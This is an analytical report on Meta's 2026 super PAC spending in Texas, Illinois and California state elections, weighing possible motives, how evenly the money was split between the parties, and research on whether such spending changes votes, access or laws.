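Meta's own proposal for protecting children would place the main duty on other companies. Meta complains of "a patchwork of different laws" on teenagers as well as on AI. It asks for legislation that would require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child can download an app. Apple and Google, which run the two main stores, would also connect a child's account to a parent's and pass the information on to Instagram and other apps.

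This proposal is probably why the umbrella committee mentioned parents in its statement of purpose. Under it, parents would oversee app use mainly by approving or refusing downloads. After they approve one of Meta's apps, Meta would still decide how it recommends posts and holds a teenager's attention. A restriction on algorithms, like the one proposed in Illinois, would take some of those decisions away from Meta.

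The proposal would also help families, because a parent would deal with one check instead of a separate one for every app, and fewer companies would need to handle proof of age. It has a drawback for Meta, which could no longer claim not to know a child's age after receiving it from an app store. But the check would not stop a child from using Instagram through a web browser.

Utah and Texas passed laws of this kind in 2025. California passed a less strict version, AB 1043, which Meta supported. From 2027, it requires device makers and app stores to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account and to tell apps the user's age range. It does not require parents to approve each download.

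Neither side of the argument about Meta's motives can easily explain its support for these laws. Meta would not ask for new laws, even ones that mostly bind Apple and Google, if it opposed all regulation, and it would be unlikely to accept different age-check laws in Utah, Texas and California if its main worry were inconsistency. It seems to care more about what a state law requires, and of whom, than about whether the states agree.

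### Which explanation fits best

Fear of a patchwork of state AI laws best explains why Meta started with California, and why it did so two months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on such laws. It explains the choice of Texas less well, because Texas had already passed a broad AI law in 2025, and by the spring of 2026 its leaders were more concerned with data centers.

The aim of protecting data centers fits Meta's spending in Texas and its television campaign, as well as the New York Times' description of the spending as concentrated in states that were considering data center moratoriums or AI bills. The aim of defending social media fits the spending in Illinois, where the proposed fee would have applied directly to Facebook and Instagram. It also explains the emphasis on parents, which the other two explanations do not.

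Nguyen raises another possibility, that Meta wanted its own committee so it could oppose candidates who favored its AI rivals. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance group, told Nguyen that Meta would lose control if it let other donors in. Meta's later conduct gives this theory little support. Meta and Google, one of its main AI competitors, contributed equally to California Leads, and Meta is not known to have attacked any candidate for siding with a competitor.

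Large states consider so many bills that any of these explanations can be made to look convincing. In 2025, for example, the Texas House passed a bill banning social media accounts for minors, but it died in the Senate. Someone who believed that Meta was defending Instagram could cite that bill to explain Meta's spending on Texas Senate races. A pending bill shows that Meta had something to lose, but not that the bill influenced its choice of candidates.

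Meta's statements cannot establish its aims either, because the company wrote them for the public and kept them general. The questions its consultants asked candidates before choosing them would be much better evidence. If the consultants asked Hancock about the data center exemption and Braun about a social media fee, there would be little doubt about what Meta wanted.

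## How evenly the money was split between the parties

Meta's super PACs backed more than twice as many Republicans as Democrats, but more of their traceable spending went to Democrats. Without the spending on one candidate, Xavier Becerra in California, more would have gone to Republicans.

### What each measure shows

| Measure | Republican | Democratic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees set up for one party | 1 | 1 | Even (two more can back either party) |
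| Money received by the party arms | $2.75 million | $2.75 million | Even |
| Candidates in Texas, Illinois and the California governor's race | 12 | 5 | 71% Republican |
| Texas spending and Meta's gift for Illinois | $1.23 million | $0.75 million | 62% Republican |
| The same, plus $1.2 million for Becerra | $1.23 million | $1.95 million | 61% Democratic |
| Fullest traceable spending on candidates by the four committees | $1.23 million to $1.4 million | $1.85 million to $2.3 million | 57% to 65% Democratic |
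| The same, plus Meta's half of California Leads' known spending | $1.23 million to $1.4 million | $3.7 million to $4.2 million | 73% to 77% Democratic |

The $750,000 counted for Illinois is the amount Meta gave Making Our Tomorrow, but the committee spent closer to $650,000 there. Using the lower figure raises the Republican share in the first two states from 62% to 65%. The fuller totals use the lower figure, and they also allow for uncertainty about how much META California paid to support Becerra and for the higher total in the Republican arm's tax filings. California Leads' three known candidates were all Democrats, and adding them brings the candidate count to 12 Republicans and 8 Democrats.

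Meta spent almost as much on Becerra as on all 12 Texas Republicans. Campaigning for governor of California costs far more than campaigning for a Texas House seat, so the dollar totals partly reflect how expensive each race is. Counting candidates instead ignores the amounts spent, so Janie Lopez, who got $9,000 of help in Texas, counts as much as Becerra.

The payments to the party arms are probably better evidence of Meta's intent. Each arm received the same amount, which suggests that Meta budgeted equally for the two parties. By July the Republican arm had spent about half of its money and the Democratic arm about a quarter. Most of that gap comes from the $495,000 spent in support of Kelly Hancock, the losing candidate for Texas comptroller. Without Hancock, Meta's spending in Texas would have been about $735,000, not much more than in Illinois.

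All these figures leave out money that nobody has traced to a candidate. By late July, META California had spent $2 million to $2.5 million on top of its known payments for Becerra and a housing bond. The Democratic share of the four committees' spending could be as low as 32% if all of that money went to Republicans, or as high as 78% if it all went to Democrats. The higher end is more likely because Democrats hold more than two-thirds of California's legislature, though some of the money must have gone to consultants and polling.

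Spending in other states could shift the total toward Republicans. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a Tech Oversight Project count of more than $20 million of AI money in state races by August, most of it from Meta and Google. That is about twice the known spending of Meta's committees and California Leads combined. The money was concentrated in Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas, and Republicans controlled the legislature in six of those eight states. The count doesn't show how much of the money in each state came from Meta. But if Meta spent another $450,000 to $1.1 million on Republicans outside Texas, its spending on the two parties would be equal.

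### Why a funder uses separate arms

Advertisements from Leading the Future, a rival network, show how separate arms can help in party primaries. In Utah, its Democratic arm told voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a candidate for Congress, because he "fought back against MAGA", according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). Its Republican arm had promoted Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". If both advertisements had carried the same committee's name, an opponent in either primary could have used one to undermine the other.

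Using separate names for the PACs keeps candidates from being associated with the other party, though opponents can still tie them to the donor. Making Our Tomorrow had no visible link to Texas Republicans, but a rival campaign in Illinois still attacked Adam Braun over support from Mark Zuckerberg.

Separate arms also suit campaign consultants. Most work for only one party, because few candidates want to share their plans with a firm that also advises their opponents. Meta's two arms used different firms, and the filings logged in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* show that the arms of Leading the Future and Public First did too. Leading the Future's Democratic arm bought advertising through Lantern Production Consultants, while its Republican arm used Summit Ridge Media Group.

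Party control of the states also matters. When Meta began spending in February 2026, Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers in Texas, and Democrats held all three in Illinois and California. A company that wants to influence the Illinois legislature needs Democratic allies, and a few Republican ones would help it little. Meta's super PACs seem to have chosen candidates accordingly. All the candidates they are known to have backed in Texas were Republicans, and all those in Illinois and California were Democrats, so the national balance comes from adding up one-sided efforts in each state.

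### How Meta's design compares with other networks

| Network | Republican arm | Democratic arm | Main funders | Main races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's committees | Forge the Future Project | Making Our Tomorrow | Meta alone | State |
| Leading the Future | American Mission | Think Big | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg Brockman | Congress |
| Public First | Defending Our Values PAC | Jobs and Democracy PAC | Anthropic and others | Congress |
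| Fairshake | Defend American Jobs | Protect Progress | Cryptocurrency companies and investors | Congress |

The model for these networks is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge writes that it raised a huge sum, punished candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked, and funded allies and potential allies in both parties. In 2024 it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat who lost a Senate primary in California, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*.

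Meta copied Fairshake's support for candidates from both parties, but apparently not its spending against candidates it opposed. The difference was clear in Illinois, where both groups were active in the March primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, a candidate for the US Senate, and nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a candidate for the House. Stratton and Ford both won their nominations.

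Leading the Future is closer to Meta's design. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, has worked for prominent Democrats and is also a spokesman for Fairshake. The other, Zac Moffatt, worked on Mitt Romney's Republican presidential campaign. In the first quarter of 2026, the network gave $5 million to each of its party arms, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Meta's umbrella committee similarly seems to have given $2 million to each of its own. But Leading the Future was much less balanced in state politics. It sent another $3 million to a Florida branch of its Republican arm, and all 18 state legislative candidates it had endorsed by August were Republicans, as Jenkins reported.

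Public First split its money unevenly from the start. In the same quarter, its bipartisan super PAC sent $740,000 to its Democratic arm and $300,000 to its Republican one. In July its parent nonprofit announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress, so a party split calculated in the spring would have been out of date by summer.

The party split of these networks is harder to calculate than Meta's because of attack advertising. By 22 June, according to the anonymous tracker, the two AI networks and Meta had spent a combined $21.6 million supporting Democrats, $16.8 million supporting Republicans and $8.6 million opposing Democrats. Of the supportive spending, 56% was for Democrats. Counting the attacks on Democrats as help for Republicans lowers the Democratic share to 46%. But nearly all the attacks were on Alex Bores in a New York Democratic primary, where any benefit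 went to another Democrat. Counting the attacks as support for Democrats instead raises the share to 64%.

The other large difference from Leading the Future is that Meta pays for everything itself. Leading the Future's donors have to agree on a common cause, while Meta could choose states where it had its own interests in data centers or social media. It could also take back $25 million without consulting anyone. The disadvantage is that all the resentment is directed at one company, whose products most voters know.

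### Whether the giving fits a search for access

In *The Financial Incumbency Advantage* (2014), the political scientists Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall measured how much holding a seat increases a party's share of donations. They compared US House and state legislative seats that a party had barely won with seats it had barely lost. These seats are otherwise much alike, so a difference in later donations should come from holding the office. A narrow win raised the party's share of donations at the next election by 20 to 25 percentage points, mainly because of interest groups seeking access.

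Meta's federal PAC broadly fits this pattern. From 2021 to 2026 it gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress, 46% of it to Democrats and 52% to Republicans, according to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. The median Democratic recipient got $3,000 in total and the median Republican $2,500. With sums that small, spread over so many members of both parties, Meta can hardly have been trying to change who won.

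The total was nearly even, but the split differed between the chambers. Democrats received 54% of the PAC's money in the House and 37% in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and got 60% of the money. The data cover only current members of Congress, leaving out candidates who lost and members who have left, so they show how Meta's PAC divided its money between the parties but not how strongly it preferred incumbents.

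In Texas and Illinois, the super PACs spent only about a sixth of their money supporting incumbent legislators. Capitol Fax's *Money can't buy me love* (2026) put Meta's final spending on Aja Kearney, who was running for a retiring Illinois legislator's seat, at $96,000. That is two and a half times the most Meta spent on any House incumbent in Texas. Kearney lost by 18 points. A company that only wanted access to legislators could have waited and given the winner a smaller amount.

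Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI groups try to elect candidates who already agree with them. Roberts was discussing congressional races, but his explanation also fits Meta's spending on open state seats. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center thinks the spending can also bring access, because politicians notice who helps them and will probably listen to an industry that is likely to spend again.

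Groups can also support the favorite for an open seat to gain access early, as Meta may have done with its late spending on Becerra. Both AI networks helped Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate for governor of Florida, even though they disagree about federal preemption of state AI laws. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support him, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to preemption. At least one network was either mistaken about his views or more interested in his goodwill.

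Of the candidates the super PACs supported, the eight Texas House incumbents best fit the explanation that Meta was seeking access. Meta gave small direct contributions to 20 California legislators but could not do so in Texas, where independent spending may have been a legal substitute.

*How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2018) tracked donations in 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014 and found that interest groups moved considerable sums to legislators who gained procedural power, for example by becoming a committee chair. Four of the eight Texas incumbents Meta backed chaired House committees in 2025: Morgan Meyer (taxes), Cody Harris (water), Cole Hefner (public safety) and Lacey Hull (human services). Taxes and water are both central to the dispute over data centers.

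Meta spent an average of about $32,000 on each of the four committee chairs and $22,000 on each of the other four Republicans. The research predicts a difference in this direction, but this is weak evidence for it. Roughly a third of House Republicans chaired a committee, so eight chosen at random would include two or three chairs on average. Meta also spent nothing on most of the other chairs.

### Bipartisanship or insurance

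Large companies often support both parties, and doing so can be a reasonable response to an issue that divides each party. Groups that want stricter AI rules also work with both sides. Chris Stewart, the former Republican congressman who helps lead Public First Action, said of AI oversight that "this isn't a partisan issue".

Critics see a worse motive for supporting both parties. Campaign Legal Center argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry pays for candidates who champion its cause "regardless of political affiliation" in order to drown out everyone else. If the industry has allies at the top of both parties, the many voters who oppose data centers may be unable to express that opposition by voting for the other party.

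This objection would be strongest if Meta had supported both candidates in the same general election, but nobody has reported such a case. Texans who disliked the Republicans Meta supported could vote for Democrats it hadn't supported, and in three House districts most voters chose the Democrat. The objection is stronger in safe seats, where the other party's candidate has little chance.

Meta's federal PAC and its direct gifts in California fit well with a more cynical view, that Meta was insuring itself against either party winning, since both supported Democrats and Republicans in the same legislature. The super PACs fit this view much less well because each state makes its own laws, so helping Democrats in Illinois doesn't protect Meta if power changes hands in Texas.

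Democrats won the Texas governorship and the state House in November. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans supported by the two national AI networks also lost in the closest congressional races. But those networks had also supported some Democrats who would serve in the same Congress, while Meta's super PAC in Texas had spent money only on Republicans. If Making Our Tomorrow still has money, it could register in Texas and begin supporting Democrats before the next election.

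## Whether the spending changed votes or laws

Meta's advertising probably won its candidates some votes, but there is no good evidence that it changed who won any race. Illinois still enacted a fee on social media companies less than three months after its primary. It is too early to judge the effect on Texas laws, because the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

### Why win rates mislead

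Eleven of Meta's 12 Texas candidates won their primaries, but two weeks later only one of its four in Illinois did. Differences between the candidates are a simpler explanation for this gap than Meta's money. Eight of the Texans were House incumbents, in a year when 72 of the 74 Republican incumbents who sought renomination got it. Eight incumbents chosen at random from those 74 would have had a 79% chance of all winning. In Illinois, three of the four candidates were running for open seats, and the fourth was an incumbent at serious risk of losing.

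Political scientists call this problem a selection effect. A group that backs likely winners will have a high win rate even if its money does nothing. A win rate can also understate the effect of money, since a group that enters only close races will often lose even if its money helps. Even if Meta's mail raised Adam Braun's share of the vote by five points, his race still counts as a defeat.

To tell whether the money changed votes, researchers have to estimate how the same candidate would have done without it. They can't do this from election returns alone, because donors choose candidates partly on information that researchers never see, such as private polls. Experiments avoid the problem by randomly assigning which voters receive the advertising.

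### What experiments say about mail and advertising

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign lists the voters it wants to persuade, and researchers randomly choose which of them get mail, a phone call or a visit. A later survey or precinct returns show whether the contacted voters were more likely to support the candidate.

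In general elections, contacting voters in the last two months raised a candidate's support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.55, so the true average could easily be zero. Kalla and Broockman attribute this mainly to party labels. Most voters support their party's candidate, and by autumn they have already learned whatever else they want to know.

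Party labels don't help voters choose in a primary, because all the candidates share the same one. The average effect in primaries was much larger, at 4.5 points, but it comes from only seven estimates and its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. The paper describes the primary effects as clear and significant, which is too strong because the interval includes zero. Some of the largest estimates also come from small studies of visits to voters' homes, including an estimate of 42 points for candidates who knocked on doors themselves. Estimates for the methods closest to Meta's were lower. The most precise study of primary mail found an effect of 1.4 points, and a study of recorded phone calls found 0.4.

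An effect of 1.4 points could decide a close primary, but the Texas candidates Meta backed did not have close primaries. Meta spent $194,000 on Trent Ashby's state Senate primary. It spent about $1.30 to $2 per vote cast in such races, which implies a turnout of about 97,000 to 149,000. If Meta's mail and advertising had reached all of those voters and moved 1.4% of them, that would have been roughly 1,400 to 2,100 votes, and Ashby won by at least 24,000.

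Meta's spending is more likely to have changed the result in Chicago, where Paul Kendrick won. He was running for an open seat in a crowded field, and Meta spent more on him than on anyone else in Illinois. These facts show only that the spending could have mattered, and Kendrick may have been the favorite anyway.

The same reasoning applies to California's November contests between two Democrats. Voters could not use party to choose between David Penaloza and Jessie Lopez, so advertising could matter as much as in a primary. One of Kalla and Broockman's experiments supports this. Canvassers in North Carolina left voters literature about two contests. It raised support by about nine points in a nonpartisan state supreme court race but by less than half that in the governor's race, where the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

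The effect of early advertising can also fade before election day. An experiment by Doherty and Adler, which Kalla and Broockman reanalyzed, tested mail in general elections for state legislatures. Mail sent months ahead initially raised support by three points, but the gain was gone when researchers surveyed the same people again closer to the election. The same mail sent late had no detectable effect. Meta's February advertising therefore probably did little in November for the three Texas House members who lost their seats.

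These experiments are a limited guide to Meta's spending. Few of them tested online advertising, which Meta bought in Texas, and the three that did took place in general elections. The experiments also hold the rest of the campaign constant, so they would not measure the effect of a rival deciding not to run after hearing about Meta's money, or of a candidate softening a position to attract it.

Kalla and Broockman did find some signs that persuasion worked in general elections when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the other side spent heavily to find voters who might care. In 2026 that exception would probably have helped Meta's opponents, since support for data centers was unpopular in both parties.

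### State elections after *Citizens United*

*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) estimates how state house elections changed when a whole category of spending became legal, whereas experiments measure the effect of a particular mailing or visit. Before 2010, about half the states, including Texas, restricted independent expenditures by corporations or unions. *Citizens United* ended those restrictions all at once. States that had never had them, such as Illinois and California, give some idea of how elections would have changed without the ruling.

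They linked the ruling to a rise of about four percentage points in a Republican candidate's probability of winning a state house race, and of ten or more in several states. A four-point rise would take a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 54%. Across the eight Texas House members Meta backed, it would add up to an expected gain of about a third of one seat.

This result is compatible with the near-zero effects in the experiments, because a small change in votes can flip a close race, and a large increase in outside money may also affect who runs and how many supporters turn out. But Republicans did very well nationally in 2010, and if that wave was stronger in the states that had restricted spending, money would not explain all of the four points.

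The finding applies only loosely to Meta because it covers spending by all companies and unions and measures one party's advantage over the other. Meta spent most of its traceable money on contests between candidates of the same party, where a general Republican advantage is irrelevant.

*The Impact of Citizens United* (2024) examines television advertising and voters' behavior in elections for governor, and cites evidence that total independent spending rose after the ruling. Fordham (2025), in *Citizens United and the Decline of US Democracy*, a report for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, draws on research that found a shift toward pro-business policy in states that lost their spending limits. Policy is the more relevant outcome here because it is what Meta ultimately cares about. But that research measured the effect of many companies' spending over many years, so it can't show what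 one company achieved in a few months.

### Whether money gets donors a hearing

Election spending could also affect laws without changing who wins, if politicians give more time to people who help them. This is hard to study from records because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, so a friendly meeting after a contribution may only reflect an earlier friendship.

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a 2016 study by Kalla and Broockman, tested whether congressional offices give donors more access. The liberal activist group CREDO asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members who lived in the district. All the members were campaign donors, but CREDO revealed this only to some offices, chosen at random, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents. According to a news account quoted on Election Law Blog,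 12.5% of the offices told that the visitors were donors made the member of Congress or chief of staff available, compared with 2.4% of the others.

These were ordinary local donors. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman point out that none of them mentioned large gifts to super PACs, and they argue that big donors must get a hearing even more easily. That seems likely, but the extra access from a super PAC may be small for Meta. A company with lobbyists in the state capitals and a $10 billion data center under way in Texas could presumably get meetings before it spent anything on elections.

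At the local level, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that donors had better access. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, they sent public records requests to municipalities in five states, including California and Texas. But the law requires officials to answer such requests, and clerks often handle them, so there is less room for favoritism than when politicians choose whom to meet. State legislators have about as much freedom over their meetings as members of Congress, so the congressional experiment is the closer comparison.

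Neither experiment measured whether a meeting changed a vote or a bill.

### Backlash in campaigns and polls

Meta's support also gave opponents something to attack, as the campaign of Braun's rival Demi Palecek did in a press release. The Chicagoland Journal quotes Palecek calling the spending by Meta and sports-betting companies "everything wrong with our politics" and reports that she contrasted it with her own refusal of corporate PAC money. Her campaign evidently thought the connection would hurt Braun, but the attack is not evidence that it did.

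National polls suggest Palecek had chosen a promising subject. Politico's *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas that voters don’t fully support* (2026) reported an April survey of Americans by the polling firm Public First, which is not the AI network of the same name. The survey described hypothetical candidates by the groups backing them. Respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI regulation than one whose backers wanted stricter rules on AI and technology companies.

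Real voters rarely get that information so clearly. Only 9% of respondents had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. When asked which groups were spending the most on the midterms, 29% wrongly chose oil and gas, more than chose any other industry. The match-ups therefore measure how people might react if they knew who was paying. They also don't separate reactions to the money from reactions to the policy, so a voter may have rejected the candidate because of the policy alone.

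Dissatisfaction with outside money also extended beyond AI. In the same survey, 41% said special interest groups had too much influence over politics, 23% said the right amount and 12% said too little.

By October, AI money seemed to be a serious liability. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which AI money did worse than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby whose spending had become a major issue in Democratic primaries. The poll covered only selected states, so it is weaker evidence about the whole country, and it asked about AI money in general, so it does not measure the effect of Meta's mail in a particular district.

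Pollsters in 2025 more often asked about policy. In December, the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported "a bill blocking states from passing any laws regulating artificial intelligence". That question measures reactions to a politician's position, not to whoever paid for the advertisements.

Campaigns against AI did not always succeed either. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that in a Republican congressional primary in Utah that June, the state legislator Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over a proposed data center. Moore declined to oppose the project outright, called for local people to have a say over its water use, and won. Axios concluded from that week's primaries that challenging the industry was not politically toxic, but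 did not conclude that AI money hurts the candidates who receive it.

### Claims that AI money failed in November

Meta's four committees took no part in races for Congress. Those races supplied most of the evidence for several commentators who wrote after the midterms that AI money had failed or backfired. Stan put AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The biggest general-election loss was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

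After the March primaries, Brown (2026) similarly wrote in *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* that the two industries "spent big and lost often". Candidates backed by Meta's super PACs were on the Illinois ballot the same day, but Brown's examples are all federal races, and much of the money came from the cryptocurrency group Fairshake.

It is also unclear what counts as a loss for "AI money" when AI companies disagree. In one Illinois House race, a Leading the Future committee spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and a committee funded by Anthropic spent about the same amount attacking him. In New York, Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, an author of the state's AI safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too.

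The selection effect distorts these claims as much as it distorts a high win rate. In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by two leaders of the campaign group Make the Road Action, says that about half the incumbents who took money from the software company Palantir lost. To show that the money hurt them, the article would have to compare them with similar incumbents who took none. Republicans lost seats across the country, and many would have lost regardless of who gave to them.

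In Texas, the House incumbents Meta backed in competitive districts lost at about the same rate as other Republicans in such districts. There is no sign that Meta's support helped or hurt them, but it backed just four such incumbents, so only a very large effect would be noticeable.

Ballot measures on data centers are better evidence of public hostility to them. Stan reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures in November. That figure probably overstates national opposition, though, because places where many residents already object are more likely to hold such votes.

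### The Illinois fee

Illinois legislators approved Governor JB Pritzker's social media fee on 1 June 2026 as part of a broad tax bill, SB 3019. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois to Tax Online Ads, Social Media, Prediction Markets* (2026) sets out the rates, which rise with the number of users a platform has in the state. A platform with more than a million Illinois users pays $165,000 a month plus 50 cents for each user above the first million. A platform with five million users would owe about $2.2 million a month, or $26 million a year, which is about 35 times what Meta gave its Illinois committee.

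The bill also imposed a 10% tax on gross receipts from targeted advertising in the state, for companies that take in more than $1 million a year from it. Targeted advertising is Meta's main source of revenue. The Illinois Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, expected the tax and the fee to raise about $200 million each. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, so Meta faces two new charges in Illinois, one more than the governor proposed in February.

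Meta's spending failed to prevent the law. It had little chance of doing so by electing new legislators, because the winners of the March primary would not take office until January 2027. Of the four candidates Meta backed, only Jaime Andrade was a member of the legislature that passed the bill. The spending could have affected the vote on the bill only by making sitting legislators grateful to Meta or afraid of it.

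The fee was also unusually hard to block because the governor had proposed it and it helped pay for a $55.9 billion budget. A legislator who wanted to spare Meta would have had to vote against the whole revenue bill or persuade the leadership to remove the fee. The House passed the bill 73 to 41, and the Senate passed it 36 to 19.

Under the Illinois constitution, a bill passed after 31 May needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each chamber (71 in the House and 36 in the Senate) to take effect before the following June. The bill got exactly 36 votes in the Senate, so one fewer could have delayed the new charges by five months. Meta had supported nobody for the state Senate. But party leaders often gather only as many votes as they need, so the narrow margin doesn't mean that Meta nearly won.

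One defeat is also weak evidence about other bills. Companies often get what they want before the final vote, when sponsors remove a provision or a committee never takes up a bill. With SB 3019, for example, business groups persuaded legislators to drop Pritzker's plan to abolish the state's independent tax tribunal, which the final vote count doesn't show. If Meta's spending helped weaken a restriction on algorithms for minors, the evidence would be in successive drafts and lobbying meetings. Even then, the super PAC's effect would be hard to separate from that of Meta's ordinary lobbying.

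### Texas before the 2027 session

The Texas legislature convenes on 12 January 2027 for a session of up to 140 days. Floor votes on most bills usually come after the first 60 days, so evidence of how Meta's candidates vote on data centers will probably not appear before mid-March.

Three of the candidates Meta helped have already supported limits on data centers, an early sign that its help did not keep them silent on the issue. They might have gone further without Meta's support, but there is no way to observe that.

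Joan Huffman's bill to repeal the sales-tax exemption for data centers will be a more informative test, because it would cost Meta money rather than just require practices that many operators already follow. But a vote against repeal would not prove that Meta's money had worked, because many Texas Republicans dislike raising taxes on business and Meta may have chosen its candidates for that reason. Ashby and Cook have voting records from their years in the Texas House, so a sudden departure from those records would be stronger evidence of influence than a single vote.

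The larger problem is that only eight of Meta's candidates survive. Researchers could compare them with Republicans from similar districts whom Meta did not support, but a difference of one or two votes could easily be chance. Democrats will also control the House and the governor's office. Whether the exemption survives or ends in 2027, the change of party control will be a more likely explanation than the $1.23 million Meta spent before the primary.
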